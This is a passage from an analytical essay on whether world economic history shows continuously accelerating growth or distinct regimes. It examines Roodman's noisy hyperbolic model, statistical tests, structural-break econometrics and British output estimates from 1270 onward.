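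Roodman's preferred estimates imply larger random swings in recent output than the data show. Under these estimates, the typical random swing in a single year is about 1.5% of output in the year 1 and about 10% in 2019, but growth in Roodman's own series stayed between 2.9% and 4.3% in every year from 2011 to 2019.

### How each observation is scored

Starting from output of $397 billion in 1700, the equation gives a probability distribution for output in 1820. The score for 1820 is the logarithm of the probability density at the actual figure, $741 billion. The calculation then starts from $741 billion to score 1870, and so on through the series. Roodman adds up the scores and searches for the values of s, B, δ and σ that maximize the total, a method called maximum likelihood.

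The equation gives a distribution for output after any length of time, so the gaps between figures can differ in length. Scoring each figure from the one before keeps one bad millennium from spoiling the whole fit, as it could with Hanson's hyperbola.

To allow for poor data, Roodman multiplies each score by a weight based on the uncertainty ranges in the HYDE database. Observations for 10,000 BCE count about a third as much as modern ones, those for the year 1 about half as much, and those for 1700 about nine tenths as much.

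Roodman tested his diffusion model and Kremer's method on histories simulated from the diffusion model, with a true B of 0.552. The diffusion model's estimates scattered around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05, while those from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were slightly too high on average. The diffusion model was bound to do better on histories it had generated, but the comparison shows how much precision Kremer's method loses if Roodman's description of history is correct.

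### The estimates

Roodman dated the paper 15 June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. The data still end in 2019, and nobody seems to have published a refit that includes later years.

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series. They start either a million years ago or in 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 they use either annual figures or one figure per decade. The last two columns give the results of two tests, explained below, in which a small number is evidence against the model.

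| Series begins | Data after 1950 | B | Standard error | Test for even spread (p value) | Test for independence (p value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 0.03 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 million BCE | Every decade | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every decade | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.007 |

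Roodman mildly prefers the last row. Its data start after language evolved, which may have changed how ideas spread, and leave out the yearly ups and downs of the modern economy. Booms there tend to be followed by slumps, which makes growth look slower when output is high and so pulls B down.

With a B of 0.55, a tenfold larger economy grows about 3.6 times as fast. The estimate for population alone is 0.56, about half of Kremer's, probably in part because Roodman's data include several more decades of slowing population growth. Adding two decades of levelling growth had already lowered Kremer's weighted estimate from 1.22 to 1.03.

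When Roodman lowered all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, B fell to 0.49, and when he raised them, it rose to 0.62. Raising them multiplied output by 2.7 in 10,000 BCE and by 2.1 in the year 1. Switching to De Long's output series, with both series ending in 2000, lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52. B stays well above zero in all of these tests, but none of them changes the figure for the year 1 without also changing the neighbouring figures. Whether the data show growth accelerating before 1500 depends most on the year 1 figure.

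A further test compares the model with plain exponential growth plus shocks and rejects exponential growth (p < 0.001). But everyone agrees that growth has not had a single constant rate for 12,000 years, and the test doesn't distinguish one accelerating process from two regimes with a jump between them, because it would reject exponential growth in either case.

Roodman also used B to estimate how the returns to spending on technology change as technology advances, where zero means they stay constant. The estimate is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. The comparable figure for American research between 1930 and 2015 was −3. If the long-run estimate is right, ideas have become much harder to find recently, but this was not the case over most of history. However, the long-run estimate depends on the same disputed B and on assumptions about how the other inputs behave.

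### Histories that might have happened

Once fitted, the model can generate alternative histories from the same starting point by drawing different random shocks. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* shows twenty such runs from 10,000 BCE. Output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in one run, and in others it still has not by 5000 CE. The median date is 1527. This fits the noisy-acceleration account, in which the date of the Industrial Revolution was largely luck.

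Across 10,000 runs, the actual series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This test is easy to pass because Roodman estimated the parameters from the whole series, including the takeoff, and the runs spread out so widely that many quite different histories would also fall near the middle.

The runs that start a million years ago do much worse, with about 98% never taking off in the fit to the full series with yearly modern data. Roodman offered two explanations. One is that humanity was very lucky, and only in a lucky world would anyone be around to write about growth. The other is that the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is". The second explanation is easier to believe, and it suggests that one set of parameters can't cover both small bands of early humans and farming societies. Christiano's version of the account is compatible with that, since he allows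 that the start of farming may have been a real break.

### Where the model fails

For a more demanding check, Roodman worked out where each actual figure fell within the range of outcomes the model gave for it. A figure higher than 80% of the outcomes, for example, is at the 80th percentile. If the model is correct, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and knowing one should not help predict the next.

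The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the percentiles are evenly spread by measuring the largest gap between the share that fall below any given level and the share that should. The preferred fit passes with a p value of 0.49, so a correct model would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. But Roodman noted that the fit may pass only because 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. Both fits with yearly data fail, perhaps partly because the oversized random swings would make calm years bunch together near the middle of the range.

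The preferred fit fails the independence test (p = 0.007). If shocks were independent, a correlation at least this strong between neighbouring percentiles would appear only seven times in a thousand.

The pattern of the failure is more informative than the p value. The percentiles for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are successively higher, and those since 1960 are successively lower. The table below shows why. Its middle column gives the growth the equation produces without shocks, using the preferred estimates and starting each interval from its actual initial output.

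| Interval | Growth per year from the equation | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.46% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.61% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.78% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1940 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 1940–1950 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.8% | 3.9% |
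| 2010–2019 | 7.4% | 3.6% |

Actual growth is higher than the equation predicts in every interval until 1980 except the 1940s, and lower in every interval since. Predicted growth keeps rising smoothly, whereas actual growth rose quickly and then levelled off. Garfinkel's hypothetical jump from zero to 2% growth would produce the same kinds of errors, and these errors are Erdil's main evidence for a phase transition.

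The early part of the series has a similar, less discussed mismatch. For an economy the size of the world's in the year 1, the equation gives growth of 0.16% a year, but output in Roodman's series grew by only 0.04% a year over the next thousand years. The model can account for this only as bad luck through most of the first millennium. A different population figure for the year 1 could make the shortfall larger or smaller.

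### Forecasting from earlier data only

The percentiles above are partly circular, because the model's parameters come from data that include the observations being tested. Roodman therefore repeated the check, fitting the model only to data from before each date and simulating forward. When fitted to data through 1700, the model puts actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile. In the debate with Garfinkel, Roodman described this as a p value of about 0.1, because an outcome that extreme in either direction would occur about one time in ten.

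One result like this is weak evidence of a break. But the observations for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those dates include the fast growth just before them. The four observations since 1990 are all low. If the percentiles were independent, the chance of finding three in a row above the 90th somewhere among the 14 dates would be about 1%. This figure overstates the evidence for a break a little, because Roodman noticed the run after seeing the results, and other striking patterns were possible.

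Roodman wanted to know whether the episodes in the historical record could be noise around one accelerating trend. He told Garfinkel that within the structure of his model, "the answer was no", and he concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

This forecasting test begins in 1600 because earlier dates had so few observations before them that the fitting procedure often broke down. The test therefore leaves out the farming millennia, where the two accounts differ most. Roodman reported the percentile for 1820 but no estimate of B from the data through 1700, which would be the most useful number to compare with Garfinkel's range.

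### Income per person

The model fits output per person worst. For the world average, B is 1.7 (standard error 0.34), and the fit fails the test for an even spread. For France, which Roodman used as a stand-in for the frontier economy because its records are good, B is 0.95 (standard error 0.26). Both estimates are high because the series are nearly flat for thousands of years and then rise steeply, and only a strong scale effect can produce such a sharp bend.

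When the model runs forward from 10,000 BCE with a scale effect that strong, the median simulated history reaches infinite income per person by about 6600 BCE in both cases. Noise in a single accelerating variable therefore doesn't explain why income stayed near subsistence until the nineteenth century.

This failure counts less against the noisy-acceleration account than it might appear to, because it shows that one variable is too few but doesn't show that growth passed from one regime to another. Roodman had warned that the equation was poorly suited to income per person, since people don't reinvest income per person in itself. Kremer's fuller model, which needs at least two variables, does produce the long flat stretch and the bend.

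### What independent shocks leave out

Roodman's model is the most careful statistical version of noisy acceleration so far, but it differs slightly from the account Christiano defends. Each draw of dW is independent of earlier ones. A good century raises output, and through B it raises later growth a little, but it doesn't make favorable shocks more likely in the next century. In Christiano's account, mild autocorrelation would make them more likely.

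The failed independence test therefore rules out independent shocks, but it fits both persistent shocks and a change of regime. High errors should follow high errors throughout the record if shocks persist, and around the change if the regime changed. In Roodman's figures, the errors are high from about 1820 to the 1970s, with one interruption, and low from then until 2019. These two centuries are short compared with the waves of 500 to 1,500 years that Hanson's formula leaves unexplained, but they contain almost half of the record's doublings of output, so shocks would have to be quite persistent to produce this pattern by chance.

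Christiano acknowledged the gap in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He said that on either account a stagnant doubling is more likely to be followed by another stagnant one, whereas Roodman's model treats doublings as independent. The model therefore understates how far real histories could stray from the average path, and so how uncertain the date of the takeoff would have seemed to a forecaster in the Middle Ages.

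## How to compare the two models on the same data

Persistent shocks and a change of regime would both explain why the errors in Roodman's model run in one direction for so long. Choosing between them requires fitting both models to the same data and accounting for how flexible each one is. Most published work shows only that a model fits closely, which is easy to achieve.

### What a close fit proves

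*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to world output from the year 1 to 1973 and reports that the curve accounts for 99.56% of the variation (R² = 0.9956). But R² calculated on output itself depends almost entirely on the last few dates, when output was largest.

If world output had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown steadily at 2% a year, the best-fitting hyperbola through the ten dates between 1 and 1973 in Maddison's tables would have an R² of 0.96, even though it would put output in 1700 at about 19 times its true level. The real figures follow a hyperbola more closely than these hypothetical ones, but an R² this high is almost no evidence about whether growth was accelerating before 1700.

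Regressing growth rates on output has a similar problem, as Garfinkel pointed out in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. In the same imaginary world, growth never depends on size. But if we divide the years from 1200 to 2000 into half-centuries and choose s and B to minimize the squared errors in the growth rate, we get B = 0.33, and a standard test rejects constant growth (p ≈ 0.005).

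| Interval | True growth per year | Growth per year from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1200–1700 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1700–1750 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1750–1800 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 1800–1850 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 1850–1900 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 1900–1950 | 2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–2000 | 2% | 2.5% |

The estimate also depends on how much of the flat period the researcher includes. If the data start in 200 instead of 1200, B rises to 0.46, although the economy hasn't changed. As Roodman expected, the errors are more informative than B. The formula is too low after the jump and too high at the end.

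Garfinkel concluded from this that when a growth rate has recently risen a lot, a superexponential curve will often be the simplest one that fits acceptably, but will probably forecast badly because a one-off change is usually the better explanation.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a statistical break as evidence of a sudden change. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that a test for structural breaks will eventually report a break in any trend that steepens continuously, even if nothing sudden happened. The date it reports "need not mark an event". The paper is about global warming, but the logarithm of output also steepens continuously whenever B is above zero. A significant break around 1800 would therefore show only that growth was not constant, which nobody disputes.

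Even climate researchers, who have far better data, struggle to date when an acceleration first became detectable. Vera-Valdés used 672 monthly temperatures from 1970 to 2025, and acceleration is statistically significant over the whole period in all five major datasets. The paper then repeats the test on 432 overlapping periods with progressively later end dates, using a stricter threshold because running many tests makes false positives more likely. Acceleration is then significant in only three of the five datasets. Garfinkel's population regressions also used progressively later end dates, and a similar correction would push the date at which B becomes clearly positive later than about 1750.

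### The price of extra parameters

A model with more parameters will almost always fit better, because it can bend to follow the noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to correct for this:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations, and L the probability the fitted model gives to the data. The model with the lower BIC is better by this measure. Roodman's model has four parameters and Hanson's formula has eight. With 30 observations, the extra four raise the first term by 4 × ln(30) = 13.6. To offset this, Hanson's formula needs a log-likelihood, ln(L), that is 6.8 higher, which means it has to make the data about 900 times as probable. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, it has to cut the sum of squared errors by about 36%.

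Hanson's eight parameters don't include the typical size of the errors, whereas Roodman's four do. Counting it as a ninth parameter raises the required gain in log-likelihood to 8.5. The Akaike information criterion, another common correction, subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood for each parameter whatever the sample size, so four extra parameters need a gain of only 4, which means making the data about 55 times as probable. A fit can therefore pass the Akaike test and fail the stricter one.

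One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* found it only mildly compelling that a single accelerating process needs fewer parameters, because experience with similar systems should easily outweigh a difference in complexity. Christiano replied that even if someone thought three exponentials as likely as one accelerating process before seeing any data, they would have to spread that belief over every possible set of doubling times and dates. Each particular set would then be less probable than a particular version of a simpler model. The BIC penalizes extra parameters by similar reasoning. With 30 observations, its penalty amounts to diluting the belief by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30, for each extra parameter.

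The commenter accepted Christiano's argument, but thought that most industries grow fast, level off and often decline, and so expected a few large surges in the whole economy too. Christiano replied that productivity in most industries improves fairly continuously for decades. Garfinkel thought that the historians' accounts and the differences between modern and premodern economies deserved at least as much weight as simplicity.

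The BIC can only rank the models it is given. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) uses it on British GDP. A single exponential scores 27.6, two joined exponential segments score −881.9, four score −995.5 and five score −984.0. Seven segments is the preferred model in the text, although four have the lowest score in the table. The segmented models score far better than a single exponential, but the paper does not compare them with a continuously accelerating curve. The BIC also treats the errors as independent. If they persist over time, each new segment can fit a long run of shocks, and the BIC will count the better fit as strong evidence for another break.

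### Shocks that last

The obvious way to improve the noisy model is to let its shocks persist:

growth in period t = s × (output)^B + e(t)

e(t) = ρ × e(t−1) + new noise

Here e(t) is the shock in period t and ρ (rho) is the autocorrelation, the share of a shock that carries over to the next period. With ρ = 0.5, the direct effects of a shock add up to twice its initial effect. After many periods, the spread of possible outcomes is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be with independent shocks of the same typical size, before counting the effect of output on later growth.

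The value of ρ means little without the length of a period. Suppose shocks lose half their strength every 100 years. The share left after one doubling of output depends on how fast the economy is growing:

| Doubling time | Share of a shock left after one doubling |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| 350 years | 9% |
| 100 years | 50% |
| 20 years | 87% |

If shocks to growth fade at a constant rate per year, growth rates in successive ancient doublings are practically independent, while those in successive modern doublings are nearly identical. If shocks fade at a constant rate per doubling, they last for centuries in a farming economy and a few decades in a modern one.

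Christiano's view that speed-ups happen on a timescale set by the current growth rate fits the second version better. The waves of 500 to 1,500 years that Hanson's formula leaves unexplained also fit it better, since a farming economy took about that long to double. But rulers and generations do not last fifty times longer in a slow economy, so some shocks should fade over a fixed number of years, whatever the growth rate.

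We can now ask how surprising a long run of similar errors is. If shocks follow a bell curve and ρ is 0.5 per doubling, neighbouring shocks have the same sign two times in three. Take ten doublings in which the first few errors are all positive and the rest all negative. Among the nine neighbouring pairs, there are eight matches and one switch. If we treat the signs as a simple chain, in which each depends only on the one before, the probability of this pattern is

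(2/3)^8 × (1/3) ≈ 1.3%

With independent shocks, the probability of this pattern is (1/2)^9, or about 0.2%, if the switch must come at one particular place. If the switch can come anywhere, the probability is 2% with independent shocks and 12% with mild autocorrelation (ρ = 0.5), so the pattern is not very surprising if the shocks are mildly autocorrelated. A ρ of 0.5 makes the pattern 6.7 times as likely as independence does, which is slightly more than the factor of 5.5 by which the BIC penalizes adding ρ to the model.

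But one switch in nine pairs best fits a ρ of about 0.94, which means much stronger persistence than 0.5. Someone who defends noisy acceleration by estimating ρ from the data may end up with shocks that last as long as regimes.

In the actual data, Roodman's equation switches between being too low and too high three times over the twelve intervals since 1700. If the intervals were equally long, there would be three or fewer switches about 47% of the time with ρ = 0.5 and 11% of the time with independent shocks. The signs alone are weak evidence because they don't show how large the errors are.

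### Where the two accounts meet

A shock could stay the same from one doubling to the next instead of fading, with a probability p at each doubling that a new, independent shock replaces it. Each stretch between replacements is then a regime, and the correlation between shocks k doublings apart is (1 − p)^k. Fading shocks with ρ = 1 − p have the same correlations at every distance, so we can't tell a sequence of regimes from gradually fading shocks by their correlations alone. A ρ of 0.5 corresponds to regimes that last two doublings on average, and a ρ of 0.875 to regimes that last eight, about the length of Hanson's hunting and farming modes.

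The record is too short to distinguish a true ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.875. Output has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, and estimates of ρ from series this short tend to be too low. By the usual approximation, the estimates would average about 0.3 and 0.6 respectively, with a typical error of 0.2 either way.

The regimes in the phase-transition account also get faster, and the noisy account has an equivalent for that too. If growth becomes 20 times as fast once every eight doublings, the growth rate rises with output at an average scale effect of log₂(20) ÷ 8 = 0.54, almost exactly Roodman's preferred estimate of B. Smaller and more frequent speed-ups can give the same average:

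| Doublings between speed-ups | Size of each speed-up |
|---|---|
| 8 | 20-fold |
| 4 | 4.5-fold |
| 2 | 2.1-fold |
| 1 | 1.45-fold |
| 0.1 | 4% |

The first row is a phase-transition model, and the last is nearly the superexponential formula. Christiano's picture, in which each doubling has a fair chance of a speed-up, lies in between. As shocks become rarer and more persistent, a noisy accelerating process gradually becomes a sequence of regimes, with no sharp boundary between the two. The remaining question is whether a few large speed-ups or many small ones account for most of the acceleration, and the record has few doublings from which to judge.

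### Breaks and persistence in econometrics

Economists ran into the same problem with modern data. A series has a unit root (ρ = 1) if its shocks never fade. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, proved that if a series fluctuates around a trend with one break, standard tests that don't model the break cannot reject a unit root, however long the series is, so temporary shocks look permanent.

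Perron then built tests that allow for a break and applied them to 14 American economic series, treating the crash of 1929 as a sudden drop in level. The tests rejected a unit root in 11 of them. They also rejected it in postwar output when he allowed the trend to become flatter in 1973. Perron noted that these results depend on treating the crash and the slowdown after 1973 as events from outside the ordinary process. Christiano and Garfinkel disagree about whether to make the same assumption about the Industrial Revolution.

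Perron had chosen the break dates in advance, knowing what happened in 1929 and 1973. When Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, estimated the date from the data instead, they found less evidence against a unit root. Searching for the best date means running many tests at once, which raises the threshold for significance. For a break in a single parameter, the test statistic must exceed about 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level if the date is fixed beforehand, but nearly 9 if it is the best date in the middle 70% of the sample. A test for a break in 1760 or 1800 needs something close to the higher threshold if the date was chosen because growth visibly changed around then.

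Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended these methods to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and so on, until another break improves the fit too little. With enough data, it finds the right number of breaks if the researcher makes the test stricter as the sample grows. *Estimating breakpoints between climate states in the Cenozoic Era* (2024) simulated 1,000 series of 500 observations with known breaks for each design, and found that persistent errors made the break dates harder to estimate. In one of the models, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true date less than 95% of the time, although they did better when the breaks were large. The industrial takeoff was large, but the world output series has only about 35 observations since 10,000 BCE, far fewer than the simulated series.

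Even with modern data, the result can depend on the choice of test. *Optimal break tests for large linear time series models* (2025) looked for breaks in models of GDP growth and in its relationship to oil prices. A standard test found breaks, but a more robust one gave mixed results. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) reviews tests for a change in a trend's slope that remain valid whether shocks fade or are permanent. A test of the takeoff would need this property, but these tests rely on large-sample theory, and a few dozen unevenly spaced estimates are too small a sample for that.

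Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, studied the case closest to the growth dispute. A series has long memory if the effects of its shocks fade very slowly, which puts it between ordinary persistence and a unit root. Diebold and Inoue proved that a series with occasional jumps in its average meets a standard definition of long memory if the chance of a jump shrinks at a suitable rate as the series gets longer, so that any sample contains only a few jumps.

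They then simulated 10,000 series for each of many combinations of length and jump probability. With 1,000 observations and one jump expected on average, a standard test rejected the hypothesis that shocks fade quickly in 52% of the series and the hypothesis that they are permanent in 54%. A researcher would often conclude that shocks faded slowly, when the average had only jumped once or twice. The test was also unreliable on short series. With 100 observations and almost no chance of a jump, it wrongly rejected quickly fading shocks in about 17% of cases, although its nominal error rate was 5%.

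Diebold and Inoue's *Long Memory and Regime Switching*, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2001, kept the central result of their working paper. In the working paper, they had concluded that in cases like these long memory and structural change are "effectively different labels for the same phenomenon", and that it is of doubtful value to argue about which is true. They added that long memory could be a convenient description for forecasting even if structural change was the true process. Erdil made a similar concession about the noisy model in 2022.

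Shi is more hopeful. *Can we distinguish regime switching from long memory?* argues that researchers may be able to tell the two apart if they control for what causes the confusion, and tries to do so for financial series. But financial markets produce a new price every day, while there are only a few dozen estimates of world output before 1950.

### Scoring forecasts century by century

Christiano proposes refitting both models every 100 years and scoring their forecasts of the next century. This automatically penalizes a model with too many parameters, because it makes vague or erratic forecasts while it has little data. If each forecast averages over all the parameter values that the earlier data allow, the total log score equals the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the whole record.

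A farming mode with a doubling time of 900 years predicts that output will grow 8% in a century. In the eighteenth century, output grew by about 68% on Roodman's figures. If the model allows a typical error of 10%, it misses by more than four times that and scores about 10 points less than a forecast centred on the truth. That single miss lowers the score by more than the BIC's penalty for four parameters. A phase-transition model therefore has to assign some probability to a new regime arriving in each century. Erdil's sketch does this, but Hanson's formula does not until industry is already visible in the data.

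Christiano guessed that Roodman's model would win, even without autocorrelation. He drew on private attempts in which mixtures of exponentials, fitted to data up to a given year, had predicted the following century badly. But he admitted that these comparisons lacked a formal model written without hindsight by someone who believed in regimes. He offered to let Erdil choose the data (Britain, Europe, the whole world or the world since 1000) and to leave out autocorrelation unless Erdil included it. Erdil did not yet have a formal model to enter.

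Nobody seems to have published this comparison since, but several people have run parts of it. Roodman refitted a noisy model before each date from 1600 and worked out where the next observation fell in the model's predicted distribution, but didn't compare it with another model. Hanson refitted two formulas at only one date, 1900, and gave no probabilities. Garfinkel used population data to compare a plain exponential with a hyperbola in which B is 1. The exponential had smaller squared errors from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and the two did about equally badly when the data began in 10,000 BCE. The curves have the same number of parameters, so neither has an advantage in flexibility, but both lack shocks that feed into later growth, and the true B could be between 0 and 1.

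Forecasting one century at a time from 1000 to 2000 would give only ten forecasts, and most of the early ones would be scored against output figures that Roodman interpolated. One or two centuries around the takeoff would probably determine the result.

### Simulated histories that look like modes

Christiano also suggested simulating Roodman's model and fitting sums of exponentials to the output. He expected that ten simulated histories would look about as much like a sequence of modes as the real one does. Erdil agreed the experiment was worth doing and hoped to run some simulations. No results seem to have appeared.

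A convincing version would go roughly like this:

1. Simulate a thousand histories from the noisy model, with and without persistent shocks.
2. End each one when output reaches its 2019 level, because the simulated takeoffs come thousands of years apart.
3. Record output only about as often as the real series does, and add errors of the size historians expect.
4. Fit Hanson's formula and the superexponential formula to each history, and note how much better Hanson's does.
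5. Count how many simulated histories favour Hanson's formula as strongly as the real one.

If 200 of the thousand simulated histories do, the good fit of the growth modes is weak evidence for regimes, but if only five do, it is strong evidence. The same exercise should then be run in reverse, with histories generated by Erdil's five-parameter sketch, to show how often a world with real regimes would look like a smoothly accelerating one. Nobody has done this, probably in large part because nobody has fixed the values of the five parameters.

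### Erdil's question about eightfold growth

Erdil doubted that average scores were the right test for sudden jumps, so he proposed a narrower one. It compares how well the models estimate the probability that output will grow more than eightfold in the next T years, where T is the number of years output most recently took to double. Erdil guessed that a phase-transition model would do better on this test than a superexponential model with the same number of parameters, even if its overall log score was worse.

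Christiano objected that the answer is almost always no, so the test mostly measures how low a probability each model gives to a yes. He counted at most one yes, which rested on guesses about early populations, and expected the result to depend heavily on the modelling choices. Erdil counted two yeses, one for each transition.

On Roodman's figures, the industrial takeoff counts as a case. Output in 1700 had taken about 400 years to double, and by 2019, about 320 years later, it had grown 185-fold. Output in 1820 had taken about 155 years to double, and over the next 155 years it grew more than twentyfold. By 1900, the previous doubling had taken only about 40 years, and over the next 40 output grew about 2.4-fold. Starting dates across several centuries therefore qualify and later ones don't, but all the qualifying dates since the Middle Ages reflect the same takeoff. Erdil seems right that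 there are two cases, which is very few for ranking models.

Christiano's worry about modelling choices is easy to confirm. In a superexponential economy without shocks, the answer depends only on B. With B = 0.55, output roughly triples in the next T years, so the answer is always no. With B = 1, output reaches infinity after exactly T years, so the answer is always yes. The answer switches from no to yes at a B of about 0.88. Adding shocks makes the answer a probability, which still depends strongly on B. A regime model is also sensitive to its assumptions. If regimes last eight doublings on average and the next one is much faster, the probability is a little over 10% at any time, and it would be twice that if regimes lasted four.

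Christiano did not see what grounds anyone could have for rejecting a model that gave the data a higher probability than its rivals did. Erdil accepted that a better score would be a reason to take the noisy model seriously, but he still did not trust it on this kind of question. In particular, he thought it dangerous to tune the autocorrelation to recent history and then forecast the next 50 or 100 years.

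## Britain from 1250 to the present

England has an output estimate for every year since 1270, while world output has only a few dozen estimates on which to compare the two accounts. Britain also industrialised first, so any break should appear early in its record, without the blurring that comes from combining countries that industrialised at different dates.

### Counting output sector by sector

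In 2015 Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell and three other economic historians published annual national accounts for England from 1270 to 1700 and for Great Britain from 1700 to 1870. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, explains how they estimated farming, industry and services separately.

The farming estimates use crop yields and livestock numbers from manor accounts up to 1492, from inventories of dead farmers' goods between 1553 and 1720, and from farm account books after that. Multiplying the yields by the national acreage gives crop output, and a similar calculation gives livestock output. The industry estimates use records such as wool exports, dues on tin, the number of blast furnaces at work and the number of book titles. The services estimates use customs and tax records, but housing and domestic service are assumed to have grown as fast as population.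 The three sectors are combined using weights from an 1841 table of the economy, carried back in time using prices and output.

No farm records cover 1492 to 1553, so the team estimated farm output for those years from wages and prices. Farming made up about 40% of the economy in 1522. Before 1541 the population figures come from counts of tenants on a sample of manors. The accounts are still far better than anything available for the world as a whole. They give these growth rates per year, for England up to 1700 and for Great Britain afterwards:

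| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1300s | 0.27% | −0.29% | −0.02% |
| 1300s–1350s | −0.52% | −0.12% | −0.64% |
| 1350s–1400s | −1.06% | 0.76% | −0.30% |
| 1400s–1450s | −0.21% | 0.15% | −0.06% |
| 1450s–1500s | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.40% |
| 1500s–1550s | 0.65% | −0.14% | 0.51% |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.62% | 0.19% | 0.81% |
| 1600s–1650s | 0.51% | −0.10% | 0.41% |
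| 1650s–1700 | −0.04% | 0.82% | 0.78% |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.49% |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77% | 0.44% | 1.21% |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34% | 0.74% | 2.08% |

Each side can find support in the last column. Output grew by an average of 0.57% a year from the 1450s to the 1600s and 0.55% over the next 150 years. Growth then rose to about twice that rate in the second half of the eighteenth century and nearly four times that rate in the first half of the nineteenth. This pattern looks like a change of regime.

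But the early part of those three centuries was a recovery from the Black Death, which killed nearly half the population. The population didn't return to its 1340s level until the early seventeenth century. Measured from the 1300s to the 1600s, output grew by only about 0.12% a year. The growth rates are then 0.12%, 0.55%, 1.21% and 2.08%, which looks much more like continuous acceleration.

A rough estimate of English output from Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of 1086, complicates this second reading. Broadberry puts the population at 1.71 million in 1086 and 4.36 million in 1270, with income per person up by about 9%. Total output therefore grew by about 0.55% a year for nearly two centuries, as fast as it did between the 1600s and the 1750s. The survey may have missed several hundred thousand people, which would lower the rate somewhat. Even so, growth of half a per cent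 a year was not new in 1600, though this time no collapse followed it.

Broadberry similarly argues that Britain pulled ahead of its neighbours in income per person mainly because it had fewer and milder periods of decline. On the phase-transition account, a farming regime should produce surges followed by relapses, and the end of the relapses would mark a new regime. The plague was instead a very bad shock on the noisy-acceleration account, and England was lucky not to have another. The British record contains only one such collapse, which isn't enough to tell which account is right.

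### Clark's rival series

All output is somebody's income, so researchers can also estimate output by adding up wages, rents and the return on capital. The economic historian Gregory Clark did this and found that incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier. In *Growth or stagnation?* (2017), Clark argues that the Broadberry team's estimate of fourfold growth in farm output between 1270 and 1870 is much too high. One of the paper's four tests is whether the harvest of 1300 would have provided enough work for the whole labour force.

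Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, trace most of the difference to one assumption. Clark multiplies the daily wage by 300 working days a year in every century. They think the working year may have been as short as 165 days after the Black Death, and more than 300 at the height of the Industrial Revolution. Someone whose daily wage doubled, but who worked 165 days instead of 300, would have earned only 10% more a year. If the working year did change this much, Clark's method overstates medieval incomes and understates later growth.

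They also object that Clark's figures require at least 18 million acres under crops in 1290, more than half of England, whereas official returns for 1871 show under 14 million. Between 1300 and 1700 the two series for farm output grow at almost the same rate, 0.11% a year for Clark and 0.13% for Broadberry and colleagues. In the eighteenth century, Clark's grows by only 0.04% a year and theirs by 0.70%. Because population rose by 70% in that century, Clark's figures imply that farm output per person fell by almost 40%, which is hard to believe of a country that did not yet import much food.

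The length of the working year is still in dispute, but the case for the Broadberry series looks stronger. Clark's series would make the takeoff in income per person later and sharper, which would fit the phase-transition account. But even in Clark's series, income per person grows slowly from about 1600.

### Where the trend bends

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to the Broadberry accounts, which they extended to 1913. Their main method joins straight lines on a graph of the logarithm of output, so that each line represents a constant growth rate:

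| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1270–1348 | 0% |
| Total output | 1353–1476 | −0.15% |
| Total output | 1477–1781 | 0.60% |
| Total output | 1782–1913 | 2.04% |
| Output per person | 1270–1663, apart from the Black Death | 0.03% |
| Output per person | 1664–1707 | 0.84% |
| Output per person | 1708–1822 | 0.27% |
| Output per person | 1823–1913 | 1.03% |

During the Black Death, between 1348 and 1352, total output fell by 27% and output per person rose by 36%.

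Christiano cited these figures to Erdil in 2022 as about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and about 2% afterwards, which matches the paper. He added that growth was nearer 1% in 1781 itself and passed 3% in the twentieth century, but the 3% figure can't come from this paper, whose data stop in 1913. His main point was that 0.6% a year was extraordinarily fast for a farming society, because output would double in a little over a century, while other farming societies took more than a thousand years. This raises the question of whether the transition had already happened by 1476.

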